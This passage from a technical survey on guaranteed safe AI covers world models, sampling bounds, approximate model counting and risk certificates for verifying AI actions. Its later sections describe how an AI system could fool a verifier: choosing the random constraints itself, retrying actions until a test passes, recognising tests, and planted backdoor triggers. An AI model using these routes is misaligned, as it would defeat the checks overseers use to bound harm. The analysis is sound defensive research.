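Bits per character and bits per dimension are average losses calculated with base-2 logarithms. A dimension is one colour value of one pixel. A perplexity of 190 means that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as it would be with 190 equally likely options.

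The difference of 0.10 bits per character on Text8 adds up to about 26 bits over a 256-character passage, so the neural model typically gives a passage at least 50 million times the probability that the circuit gives it. The circuit's divergence from the true distribution must be at least as large. That is about 18 in natural logarithms, whereas guaranteeing the tank's risk to within 10% requires a divergence of at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. English text is far more varied than the behaviour of a tank, but the comparison shows that a model can score well on a benchmark and still be far too inaccurate to support a guarantee.

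On images, some of the gap arises because the circuits model each patch of 8 by 8 pixels separately, and so miss all dependence between patches. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, used patches of 16 by 16 pixels and reached 4.64 bits per dimension on ImageNet32 with 512 hidden states per variable. This is almost as good as the 4.62 in the table, which took 16,384 states, although the two training procedures also differed in other ways.

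Shao and Liu also investigated why each doubling of a circuit's number of states improved the fit by less than the one before. Going from 16 to 32 states improved the log-probability of an image patch by 97, while going from 512 to 1,024 improved it by only 13.

They then measured how much dependence between parts of an image the circuits had learned, using mutual information, the number of bits of information that one part gives about the rest. With 2,048 states, a circuit can represent at most log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of dependence across the splits they studied. The trained circuits represented 3.62 bits on average, while the images contained an estimated 8.37 bits or more. Each doubling of the number of states added only 0.23 bits. If that trend continued, reaching 8.37 bits would take more than three billion states.

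The circuits were therefore large enough to represent much more dependence than they learned. One reason they learned so little is how training starts. Shao and Liu proved that if all the hidden states start with identical settings, standard training methods keep them identical, and the circuit never learns any dependence between the parts. Random starting settings avoid this extreme case, but some work much better than others. Shao and Liu improved the log-probability of a patch by 9 to 12 by choosing a good starting point and a good tree of dependencies early in training. For their largest circuits, that is nearly as much as the gain from doubling the number of states.

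Peharz considers the theorems about circuit size "not fully conclusive" as a case against circuits, because the field has made steady progress and tractable models often compete well with intractable ones. The recent results partly support him. Circuits have improved a great deal, and in Shao and Liu's experiments training limited the circuits more than size did. But neural models still have the lower loss in every row of the table.

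### What the average loss leaves out

Even an excellent average loss would say little about rare accidents. Take the distorted tank model from earlier, which divides the probability of every harmful case by 1,000 and slightly raises the others. Its average loss exceeds that of the correct model by

0.00118 × ln 1,000 − 0.99882 × 0.00118, or about 0.007,

which is 0.01 bits. A difference of that size would hardly be visible in the benchmark table, yet the model understates the risk by a factor of 1,000. The loss is an average over all cases, and harmful cases make up about one in 850.

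Developers can test a learned model on accidents specifically, but they may have few accidents to test it on. They can also restrict what the model has to learn. In the tank example, engineers know from the design that harm requires a faulty sensor, so they can write that rule themselves and use data only to estimate failure rates. They then need data about individual components, which fail more often than accidents happen, but they still have to check for causes that can make several components fail together, such as corrosion.

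Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that learned world models, including neural ones, can predict what will happen next well and still leave out information that a safety argument needs, such as the conditions under which the predictions hold and the limits of their uncertainty. One of her examples is a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To certify a vehicle, engineers need to know how its risk changes when visibility gets worse or its sensors become less reliable. These are causal effects, and a model with a low loss on past records can still predict them incorrectly.

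### A tractable stand-in for a language model

A tractable model can be useful even if it is much less accurate than a neural one, as long as the guarantee doesn't depend on its accuracy. Ctrl-G (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*) works this way. It makes language models obey rules about their text, such as "the text must contain the phrase 'gets cold'".

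At each step, a language model gives a probability for every possible next word. To obey the rule without distorting the text more than necessary, the system should multiply each of these by the probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule if that word comes next. Computing this second probability exactly for the language model would mean adding up the probabilities of exponentially many continuations. Ctrl-G replaces it with the corresponding probability in a hidden Markov model, as follows:

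1. Developers generate text with the language model and train a hidden Markov model on it. They do this once for each language model, whatever rules they later impose.
2. They write the rule as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a flow chart that reads the text one word at a time. For "gets cold" it has three states: no progress, "gets" was the last word, and the phrase has appeared.
3. Working backwards from the last word, a program computes the probability of satisfying the rule for every combination of hidden state and automaton state.
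4. During generation, the system multiplies the language model's probability for each word by the hidden Markov model's probability of satisfying the rule, rescales the results and picks a word at random according to them.

The third step is variable elimination on a chain, as in the pump example. It takes time proportional to the length of the text, the number of arrows in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states.

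Suppose the language model gives "close" a probability of 0.8 and "open" 0.2, and the hidden Markov model estimates the chance of satisfying the rule as 0.05 after "close" and 0.6 after "open". The products are 0.04 and 0.12, so the system picks "open" with probability 0.75. If the language model's own chance of satisfying the rule after "close" is really 0.1, the correct probability for "open" is 0.6. The hidden Markov model's error changes how likely each text is, but it can't make the system break the rule, because any word that makes the rule impossible to satisfy gets a factor of exactly zero.

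The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model but only approximate for the language model. The output follows the rule even if both models are inaccurate. On a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G included all of them in 100% of cases. Three earlier methods that don't guarantee success did so in 47% to 98.8% of cases. Ctrl-G's sentences were also closer to those written by people on most of the standard measures.

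The hidden Markov model's probabilities still affect the quality of the text. In one example, the sentence had to end with "in the park". A program that only blocked forbidden words produced an incoherent fragment and attached the phrase to the end. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park", because the hidden Markov model had made words that lead naturally to the phrase more likely from the start.

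Some rules, such as requiring "Alice" and "Bob" to appear exactly 20 words apart somewhere in the text, have no small deterministic automaton. For this rule, a deterministic automaton needs at least 3²⁰ states (about 3.5 billion) to track whether each of the last 20 words was "Alice", "Bob" or something else. A nondeterministic automaton, which may follow several paths at once and accepts a text if any path succeeds, needs only 42 states. But a text with two suitable pairs succeeds along two paths, so adding up the paths counts it twice. Circuits that aren't deterministic have the same problem.

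Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, extended the approach to nondeterministic automata. Counting the texts of a given length that such an automaton accepts is #P-complete, so their method estimates the probability of satisfying the rule instead of computing it exactly. The estimate's error has a proven limit, which users can set in advance. This limit again applies to the hidden Markov model's probability, not the language model's.

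*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations (2025)* adds neural components to hidden Markov models to make them better stand-ins for a language model. According to Shao and Liu, the language model's representation of the text so far sets the probabilities of the first hidden state, and an ordinary hidden Markov model then models the continuation. These models had lower perplexity than plain hidden Markov models at every size tested, with the largest gains on short continuations. Exact inference is still possible once the text so far is known, because the neural network runs only once and its output is a fixed set of numbers.

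### Shields for actions

In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from the results of its actions, a shield blocks actions that a model rates as too dangerous. The verifier in guaranteed safe AI can play the same role when it checks each proposed action. A shield resembles Ctrl-G, whose automaton checks rules about text directly against the text. The crucial difference for safety is that a shield's rules concern the consequences of an action, which the shield can predict only with the world model.

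A shield can calculate risk exactly from its world model and still permit an action that it should block, because the model can be wrong. In the example of the plant with variable pressure, the risk of running is 0.1 at high pressure and 0.001 at normal pressure. Suppose the pressure is high 20% of the time, but the world model puts this at 5%. A shield that can't observe the pressure then calculates a risk of 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595, and allows the plant to run under a limit of 0.01. The true risk is 0.0208, as before, which is above the limit.

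A stricter shield could block every action that might lead to harm, however unlikely. It would rely only on the model's list of possible outcomes, not on their probabilities. The list may be easier to get right, and engineers can deliberately include more outcomes than necessary. In many settings, though, the shield would block nearly everything, since few useful actions are certain to be harmless.

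### The objection that the world is too complex

A common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody could model an open environment well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this objection and mention chaotic dynamics, in which small errors grow exponentially, as one reason for it. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast of fixed accuracy by only about ten days. People and economies are also hard to predict, partly because they react to the AI system.

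Part of their reply is that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. In the tank example, suppose engineers are 99% sure that their model is right and assume that harm is certain if it is wrong. The bound on the probability of harm is then 0.99 × 0.00118 + 0.01, or about 0.0112. To certify a limit of 0.01, they would have to be more than 99.1% sure of the model. The guarantee now accounts for possible errors in the model, but in a poorly understood environment the bound may be too high to be useful.

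Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the AI systems people worry about most are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. This seems right about prediction in general, but it doesn't show that a model can be accurate, readable and tractable at the same time. An AI system might predict the world with a neural network from which nobody can compute a reliable bound. It also needs only one plan that works and can correct that plan as events unfold, whereas the verifier has to bound the risk in advance, over everything that might happen.

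Their third argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a world model down, but doing so doesn't lower the bound, and readers may trust a precise figure such as 0.00118 more than its assumptions justify.

Conservative abstraction is more practical for some environments. Engineers describe a complicated part of the world more simply, in a way that includes everything that part might do. For instance, if the model assumes that the tank's operator may be absent at any time, nobody has to predict the operator's behaviour. In the worst case the operator is always absent, so harm occurs whenever the sensor is faulty, and P(harm) is 0.01 instead of 0.00118. This bound holds however the operator behaves, and it is simpler to calculate because the operator and the valve no longer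 affect the result.

With this abstraction, the system has to stop more often or take more precautions. After the alarm rings, the worst-case probability of harm is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 0.15, compared with 0.018 in the original model. If engineers replace many parts of a model in this way, the worst cases can combine to give a bound on the probability of harm that is close to 1. An abstraction also covers only the behaviour that engineers thought to include. If frost can crack the tank while the sensor is working, the figure of 0.01 is wrong even with worst-case assumptions about the operator.

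Accurate models are most likely in narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers and self-driving cars as cases where engineers have built models by hand for known or controllable environments. They accept that building models by hand may not be possible for systems that interact directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and suggest machine-learned models for those. The benchmark results above suggest that tractable learned models still fail to capture much of the dependence between variables in complex data.

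If a world model covers only a narrow domain, the AI system has to stay within that domain while it runs. An autonomous vehicle certified for clear weather can drive into fog. Zou argues that the vehicle must then detect the change and determine what it means for safe operation. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want people to be able to audit the world model or monitor it during use. If a monitor finds that an assumption no longer holds, the backup controller can take over, provided its own safety doesn't depend on the same assumption.

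## Sampling and approximate counting with error bounds

If exact inference takes too long, a verifier can simulate the world model many times and count how often harm occurs. This only estimates the model's true probability of harm, but for some methods a theorem limits the error.

A program can simulate a Bayesian network by drawing each variable after its parents, using the row of its probability table that matches the parents' values. Donselaar (2018), in *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time*, calls this forward sampling. One run takes time proportional to the size of the network, whatever its treewidth, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of variables. The method also works for black-box simulators and for probabilistic programs that no compiler accepts, as long as every run finishes.

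### How many runs are enough

After *N* independent runs without harm, engineers can be 95% confident that the probability *p* of harm per run is at most about 3/*N*. The same bound applies to contradictions of a world model. If the specification limits *p* to one in a million, engineers need about 3 million harmless runs, because (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ, the chance of seeing no harm in *N* runs at that limit, has then fallen to 0.05. At a millisecond per run, the test takes about 50 minutes.

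Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a very different figure. It says that the chance of the observed frequency of harm differing from *p* by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*N*ε²). Setting this bound to 0.05 and ε to 0.000001 gives *N* = ln 40 / (2ε²), or about 1.8 × 10¹² runs, which would take 58 years at a millisecond each.

The second figure is much larger because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every *p*, including one half. The number of runs needed for a given additive error is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single run. At *p* = ½ the variance is 0.25, and nearly a trillion runs are necessary. At *p* = 0.000001 the variance is 250,000 times smaller. Dividing 1.8 × 10¹² by 250,000 gives about 7 million, close to the first figure.

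The less demanding test gives the one-in-a-million bound only if no run ends in harm. A system with a true risk of one in ten million passes 74% of the time, and one exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time. Engineers who tolerate one harmful run need about 4.7 million runs, and they have to choose that rule in advance. If they instead repeat a failed test until the system passes, a system at the limit has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

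Estimating the risk to within a relative error of 10% takes more runs. Pradhan and Dagum (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, give 4 ln(2/δ) / (*p*ε²) as a sufficient number, where δ is the probability that the relative error exceeds ε. The verifier can't calculate this number in advance because it depends on *p*, the probability the verifier is trying to find. Pradhan and Dagum avoid this problem with a stopping rule, under which the program keeps sampling until it has seen a fixed number of harmful runs, about 1,170 for a 10% error at 95% confidence. This takes about a million runs for the tank, 1.2 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, and 1.2 trillion for a one-in-a-billion risk.

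Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra runs than increasing precision, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a billion makes the test without failures only about seven times as long. Even so, the result is not strictly a sound upper bound, because it can be too low with probability δ, so it fits level 8 of the verifier scale better than level 9.

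No one knows whether a deterministic algorithm could do as well on every network. Donselaar shows that this question is equivalent to a central question in complexity theory, whether efficient algorithms ever need random numbers.

### How observations spoil the method

The verifier's basic query is conditional, and forward sampling cannot directly account for an observation. Rejection sampling, the method in Staton's polling example, accounts for one by discarding every run that contradicts what the AI system has observed. In the tank example, the alarm rings with probability 0.0585, so the program keeps about one run in 17. Estimating P(harm | alarm) to within 10% takes about 64,000 kept runs, or 1.1 million in total, which is still easy.

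The number of runs needed grows exponentially as observations accumulate. If alarms are ringing on ten separate tanks, the program keeps about one run in two trillion. This growth occurs even when each observation is ordinary. With 50 independent sensors, each equally likely to read high or low, every particular set of readings has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

Likelihood weighting wastes fewer runs. The program fixes the observed variables at their observed values, draws the others as usual, and weights each run by the probability of the observations given the values drawn. When the alarm is ringing, a run with a faulty sensor gets weight 0.9 and a run with a working sensor gets 0.05. The average weight over all runs estimates P(alarm). The same average, with the weights of runs without harm set to zero, estimates P(harm and alarm).

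Likelihood weighting uses every run, but it barely helps with the tank because harm is rare. About one run in 850 is harmful under likelihood weighting, while under rejection sampling about one in 940 is both harmful and kept. Pradhan and Dagum point out that likelihood weighting can take exponential time if either the observation or the event in question is very unlikely.

### Why no sampler works for every network

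Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, even to within a fixed additive error below one half. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that randomised algorithms don't avoid this hardness. If a fast randomised algorithm could achieve this accuracy with high probability, then every problem in NP would have one too, which few experts believe.

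The network built earlier from a logical formula shows why. Its node B is true exactly when the formula holds, so observing that B is true leaves only the formula's solutions. Suppose a program can estimate any conditional probability to within 0.49. We can then search for a solution as follows:

1. Ask for the probability that x is true, given that B is true. If the estimate is at least one half, the true value is at least 0.01, so a formula with any solutions has one in which x is true. If the estimate is lower, it has one in which x is false.
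2. Fix x at that value in the network and ask the same question about the next variable.
3. When every variable has a value, check whether the formula holds.

This search finds a solution if the formula has one, so if the final check fails, the formula has no solution. In (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), x is true in half the solutions, so the first estimate could favor either value. If it favors true, the next two steps must set y to false and z to true, which gives a solution.

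B is the only observation at every step, so a single observed variable is enough to make approximation hard, as Dagum and Luby (1997) also state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*. Without the observation, estimating P(B) to within an additive error of 0.49 is trivial. Conditioning on B makes approximation hard because it requires dividing by P(B), which may be as small as 2⁻ⁿ for *n* variables.

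A verifier also can't always find out in advance whether sampling will work. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that the number of runs needed for a given relative error is finite only if the probability is above zero, and that deciding whether it is above zero is NP-hard, as the formula network showed.

Dagum and Luby's 1997 paper also gives a positive result for networks without extreme probabilities. The condition concerns how much a variable's parents can change its probabilities. Each value of a variable has a ratio, which is its largest probability in the variable's table divided by its smallest. The local variance bound, Γ, is the largest such ratio in the network. In the tank example, the alarm's ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. The sensor has no parents, so its ratio is 1 even though faults are rare.

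The algorithm for such networks sets the queried variables as well as the observed ones, draws the rest, and multiplies together the probabilities of all the values it has set. It estimates P(harm and alarm) and P(alarm) separately in this way and divides one by the other. According to Pradhan and Dagum, a relative error of ε takes at most

(4Γᵏ / ε²) × ln(2/δ)

runs for each estimate, where *k* is the number of observed and queried variables. If Γ is 2 and *k* is 10, a 10% error at 95% confidence takes at most 1.5 million runs. If *k* is 30, the limit rises to 1.6 trillion. A stopping rule often lets the program finish much sooner.

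Safety models tend to violate the condition. The tank's table for harm contains only ones and zeros, so its ratio is infinite. If the program sets "harm" to true and then draws the components, only about one run in 850 gets a nonzero weight, which is no better than forward sampling. Huggins concludes that determinism makes approximation hard, and fault trees consist almost entirely of deterministic rules. Engineers could make the tank's rule probabilistic by giving harm a probability of at least 0.001 in every case, but that would nearly double the tank's P(harm), from 0.00118 to 0.00218.

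### Sampling rare failures more often

Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulation so that failures become common, then corrects for the change with weights. If the program draws a faulty sensor half the time instead of 1% of the time, each run with a faulty sensor gets weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. About 5.9% of runs are then harmful, and the weighted average still gives the correct probability of harm, 0.059 × 0.02 = 0.00118. The variance is about 53 times lower than in forward sampling, so the same accuracy takes about 1/53 as many runs.

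A bad choice of sampling probabilities can make the estimate look precise when it is wrong. Suppose an engineer believes the valve is the main danger, and so has the program draw a faulty sensor and a stuck valve in half of the runs each, but an absent operator only once in 10,000 runs. In 95% of batches of 1,000 runs, no harmful run has an absent operator. Those batches give an estimate of about 0.00018, with an apparent margin of error of 0.00002, while the true probability is more than six times as high. The method is correct on average only because an occasional batch contains a run with a weight of about 39, which raises that batch's estimate to about 0.04.

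The misleading margin is based on the spread of the observed runs. A reliable margin has to use a proven limit on the weights. Hoeffding's inequality requires 2,500 times fewer runs than in forward sampling when the largest harmful weight is 0.02, but about 1,500 times more when it is 39. The engineer would therefore see that the second design is poor.

Another rare-event method, splitting, divides the path to an accident into stages. A program might copy every run in which the pressure exceeds 100 units, continue the copies separately, and do the same at 120 and 140. If six stages each have a probability of one in ten, a few thousand runs per stage can estimate a risk of one in a million. But accidents that bypass the stages, such as a tank that cracks at low pressure, remain as rare in the simulation as they would be without splitting. If none occurs in any run, the estimate leaves out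 their risk, and there is no sign of this in the results.

Markov's inequality gives a lower bound that needs no limit on the importance weights. By this inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 20 times its average with probability at most 0.05, so dividing an importance-sampling estimate by 20 gives a lower bound on the true probability with 95% confidence. *Studies in Lower Bounding Probabilities of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (2012) develops tighter versions of this bound. A lower bound on P(harm) can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe. To show that a conditional probability such as P(harm | alarm) is low, though, the verifier also needs a lower bound on the denominator P(alarm), which this method can supply.

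### Counting with random parity constraints

Hashing-based counting achieves a small relative error even when harm is extremely rare. It uses a satisfiability solver to search for harmful cases directly, rather than relying on random samples to include one.

Suppose a model has 100 fair coins as its random inputs, and 10¹² of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations lead to harm. A simulator would need about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one harmful combination. A solver can find one quickly if the formula for harm isn't too difficult, but it can't list all 10¹². An approximate counter therefore adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint includes each variable with probability one half, and requires either an odd or an even number of the included variables to be true, chosen with equal probability.

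*Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) explains that each constraint keeps roughly half of the solutions. From 10¹² solutions, about 10¹²/2³⁴ ≈ 58 should remain after 34 constraints, few enough for the solver to list. If it finds 61, the estimated total is 61 × 2³⁴, or about 1.05 × 10¹².

The estimate is reliable because any two solutions survive the constraints independently of each other. The number that survive therefore has a variance no larger than its average. If the average is 58, the standard deviation is at most about 7.6, or 13% of the average, however the solutions are arranged. The counter repeats the process with new constraints and takes the median to make a large error unlikely, since the median can be far off only if at least half the repetitions are.

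*Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (Pote, Meel and Yang, 2025) traces the method to a 1983 procedure by Larry Stockmeyer. Stockmeyer's procedure approximates a count in polynomial time if every call to a satisfiability solver takes a single step, so approximate counting would be fast in every case if P equalled NP. In practice some calls are slow, and the method became useful only after solvers improved. Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi turned it into a working program, ApproxMC, in 2013.

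ApproxMC gives an (ε, δ) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate lies between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. A verifier can multiply the estimate by 1 + ε to get an upper bound on the true count that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

To use this for a world model, engineers have to express its probabilities as outcomes of fair coin flips. For a sensor failure rate of 0.01, twenty flips encode a number from 0 to 1,048,575, and the sensor is faulty if the number is below 10,486. This rounds the failure rate up to 0.0100002. In a fault tree where extra failures can only add harm, rounding up can't make the calculated risk too low.

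The verifier adds observations to the formula as extra conditions. To estimate the probability of harm given a ringing alarm, it counts the cases with both harm and a ringing alarm, then divides by the count of all cases with a ringing alarm. If each count is correct to within a factor of 1.1, the quotient is correct to within a factor of 1.21. Unlike rejection sampling, this method doesn't need more repetitions when the observation is unlikely. The problem is still NP-hard, but the hardness now affects how long the solver takes.

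### Accuracy and speed in practice

A small ε requires many solver calls. With the formulas that Pote and colleagues give for ApproxMC, a 10% error at 95% confidence means listing up to 1,299 solutions in each of 101 repetitions, or roughly 100,000 solver calls. Their own version, ApproxMC7, allows large errors so that it can run faster. It uses the solver only to check whether any solution remains after constraints are added, finds the largest number of constraints that leaves at least one solution, and estimates the count from that number. For a formula with about 13,000 variables and ε = 13, this takes 17 solver calls instead of 336.

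With ε = 13, the estimate may be wrong by up to a factor of 14. That is acceptable if the true risk is one in a trillion and the limit is one in a million. But that error is too large for the tank, where even an exact estimate of 0.00118 gives an upper bound of about 0.0165, above the limit of 0.01.

ApproxMC7 solved 1,072 of 2,247 test formulas within 100 seconds each, compared with 801 for the previous version. Pote and colleagues compared 698 of its estimates with exact counts. About 6% were off by more than a factor of 14, while the guarantee allows up to 20%.

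Approximate counters aren't always faster than exact ones. *CSB* (2026) describes a counter for formulas about fixed-length binary numbers, which are common in software and hardware. Its approximate mode solved 659 of 661 problems, and its exact mode solved 643. But in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026), which verifies machine-learned decision trees, the exact counter Ganak solved 721 problems and the approximate counter ApproxMC solved 579. *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (Soos and Meel, 2025) reports that a newer version of Ganak counted the solutions of 1,121 out of 1,600 competition formulas within an hour each. A verifier could reasonably try an exact counter first.

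The parity constraints are part of the difficulty because long constraints are hard for solvers, and in a formula with 13,000 variables, each constraint contains about 6,500 of them. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) notes that shorter constraints are possible but give a weaker error bound. Models with continuous quantities need further changes, which *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) develops in a counter called pact.

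### Checking an approximate count

The (ε, δ) guarantee applies to the algorithm, but a program that implements it may contain mistakes. Testing the program on a few formulas is weak evidence, because even a correct counter can occasionally be wrong. Tan and Yang (2024), in *Approximate Model Counting*, wrote a formal, computer-checked proof of ApproxMC's guarantee. They also derived a verified checker from it, so engineers can use a fast, untrusted counter and check its results afterwards.

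If the counter lists 61 solutions, a simple program can confirm that each satisfies the formula and the parity constraints. Confirming that there are no others requires a proof that no other solution satisfies both. Many solvers can produce such proofs.

Tan and Yang's checker assumes trusted randomness, and an AI system running the counter could violate that assumption by choosing the constraints itself. Harm in the tank requires a faulty sensor, so a single constraint requiring the sensor variable to be even, meaning false, removes every harmful case. The system could then give a valid proof that no harmful cases remain and report a count of zero. The verifier should therefore generate the random constraints itself, after the formula is final.

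### When an AI system can search for the missed cases

The error probability δ describes the verifier's random draws, not the AI system's behaviour. If the verifier draws new random numbers after the system has committed to an action, the system can't tailor that action to the cases the test will cover. If the verifier reuses old draws, a system with access to them can choose an action that is harmful only in the cases they missed.

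Drawing new samples for each check isn't enough if the system can keep proposing actions. Suppose the verifier allows an action after about 300 simulated runs without harm, enough to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.01. An action just above that limit passes with probability δ = 0.05, so a system that proposes ten such actions a second gets one through after two seconds on average. Lowering δ to one in a billion would increase the average time to about three years, but each check would need about 2,060 runs.

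Developers can cause the same problem without intending to deceive. If they train a million candidate systems that are all slightly too dangerous and test each at 95% confidence, about 50,000 pass. They can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. For a one-in-a-million limit, the test then takes about 17 million runs per candidate instead of 3 million.

Adjusting δ doesn't help if someone can search for the dangerous inputs. The system that is unsafe on one input in ten million passes the test of 3 million random inputs 74% of the time, and its risk under random inputs is below the limit. But an attacker who finds that input can cause harm with certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They also mention planted backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. If the trigger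 is a random 128-bit code, a random test hits it with probability 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The AI system can also do this searching itself, if it recognises the features of a test and behaves differently elsewhere.

When a capable searcher is looking for dangerous inputs, whether any exist matters much more than how many there are. If engineers can write the system's behaviour as a formula, a satisfiability solver can determine whether a dangerous input exists without random sampling, and ApproxMC7 starts with this kind of solver call. If the outcome also depends on chance, as in the pump example, the verifier needs an upper bound on the risk that holds for every choice the searcher could make.

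## Upper bounds and certificates that replace exact inference

A verifier needs only a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of harm, rather than the exact value. If that bound is within the limit, the AI system may act. For the tank, assuming that the operator is always absent gives a bound of 0.01, which is higher than the exact probability of 0.00118 but still meets a limit of 0.01.

A compiler that runs out of time can use the same idea. Suppose it has examined only the cases in which the sensor works or the valve is stuck, and has found harmful cases with a total probability of 0.0002. The unexplored cases have a total probability of 0.0098. Counting them as safe gives a lower bound of 0.0002 on the probability of harm, and counting them as harmful gives an upper bound of 0.01.

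A lower bound above the limit shows that the action is too dangerous. If the limit lies between the two bounds, the verifier can keep computing or block the action as a precaution. If the verifier has only an upper bound, and that bound is above the limit, it can't tell whether the action is too dangerous or the bound is too loose.

To bound the conditional probability of harm given an observation, the verifier needs an upper bound H on the joint probability of harm and the observation, and a lower bound S on the joint probability of no harm and the observation. The conditional probability is then at most H / (H + S). Suppose the tank's alarm rings and the compiler has examined only the cases with a working sensor. Then H is 0.009 and S is 0.0495, so the bound is about 0.15. Examining the case with a faulty sensor, a free valve and a present operator moves 0.007938 from H to S, which lowers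 the bound to the exact value, 0.018.

### Why value iteration can stop too early

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm compute the probability that a Markov decision process ever reaches a harmful state. They usually use value iteration, which starts by assigning 1 to every harmful state and 0 to every other state. Each round updates the non-harmful states, replacing each one's number with the average of its possible next states' numbers, weighted by their probabilities and assuming the most dangerous action. After *k* rounds, each number is the highest possible probability of harm within *k* steps. These numbers rise towards the true probabilities, and the program typically stops when no number changes by more than a small threshold, such as 0.000001.

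Value iteration can change its estimate very little in one round and still be far from the true value. Suppose that in each hour a plant has an accident with probability 0.0000003, closes safely for good with probability 0.0000001, and otherwise keeps running. The probability that it eventually has an accident is 3/4. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000003. That change is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports a risk of 0.0000003.

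Widely used tools have made errors of this kind. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small model with a threshold of 0.000001. Both returned 0.7248, but the correct answer was 0.75. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), value iteration in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds until about a decade ago, with no sound rule for when to stop. A lower bound on the probability of harm can make a system look safer than it is.

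Interval iteration repairs this by running a second calculation that starts from 1 instead of 0. Its numbers fall towards the true probabilities, so each is a sound upper bound whenever the program stops. For the plant, the upper bound after *k* rounds is

0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0000004)ᵏ.

It takes about 33 million rounds to bring the upper and lower bounds within 0.000002 of each other. Quatmann and Katoen's small model took about 300,000.

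The upper calculation can also get stuck. Suppose an AI system can leave a machine on standby or start it, and starting it leads to harm with probability 0.1. The highest possible risk is 0.1, but the standby state keeps its initial value of 1 because waiting leads back to that same state, so the bound is sound but never improves. Model checkers therefore first look for sets of states in which the system can stay forever, and merge each set into a single state.

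Quatmann and Katoen's method gets upper bounds sooner by tracking the probability that harm has occurred and the probability that the outcome is still open. Three quarters of the outcomes settled in the plant's first hour are accidents. The plant has only one running state, so the same fraction applies to every later hour, and the method gives exactly 0.75 after one round. With many states, the method uses the worst fraction among them. It was about 20% faster on average on practical benchmarks. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) extends guaranteed upper and lower bounds to models with an adversary.

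### A bound that is easy to check

Checking an upper bound can take much less work than finding it. Give every state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1, with x(s) = 1 for harmful states. These numbers are a valid certificate if, for every other state and every action *a*,

Σ P(s′ | s, *a*) x(s′) ≤ x(s),

where the sum covers all possible next states s′. The probability of harm starting from s is then at most x(s).

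The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The probability of harm within zero steps is 1 in harmful states and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most x(s). If the probability of harm within *k* steps is at most x in every state, then the probability within *k* + 1 steps is at most the average of x over the next states, which is at most x(s) by the inequality. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps.

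For the plant, let x be 0.75 while it is running, 1 after an accident and 0 after a safe closure. The check is

0.0000003 × 1 + 0.0000001 × 0 + 0.9999996 × 0.75 = 0.75.

This one-line check proves a bound that interval iteration took millions of rounds to approximate. A claimed bound of 0.8 would also pass, but 0.7 would fail. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) guesses an upper bound and then verifies it with this kind of check.

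In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) added such certificates to Storm and wrote a separate checker, which they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. Storm certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. With ordinary computer arithmetic, many of the certificates were invalid, because rounding to the nearest number can make a bound slightly too low. Rounding in the safe direction and updating values only part of the way in each iteration made far more of them valid.

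Generating a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually timed out above ten million, a size reached with only about 23 yes-or-no variables. The proof also doesn't cover the program that turns an engineer's readable model into a list of states, so a mistake there could produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

### Supermartingale certificates

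A certificate can be a formula instead of a list, which allows it to cover infinitely many states. A supermartingale is a quantity whose average never rises from one step to the next. To bound the probability of harm, engineers look for a function V of the state with three properties:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every harmful state.
3. In every other state, the average of V after the next step is at most its current value, or E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state).

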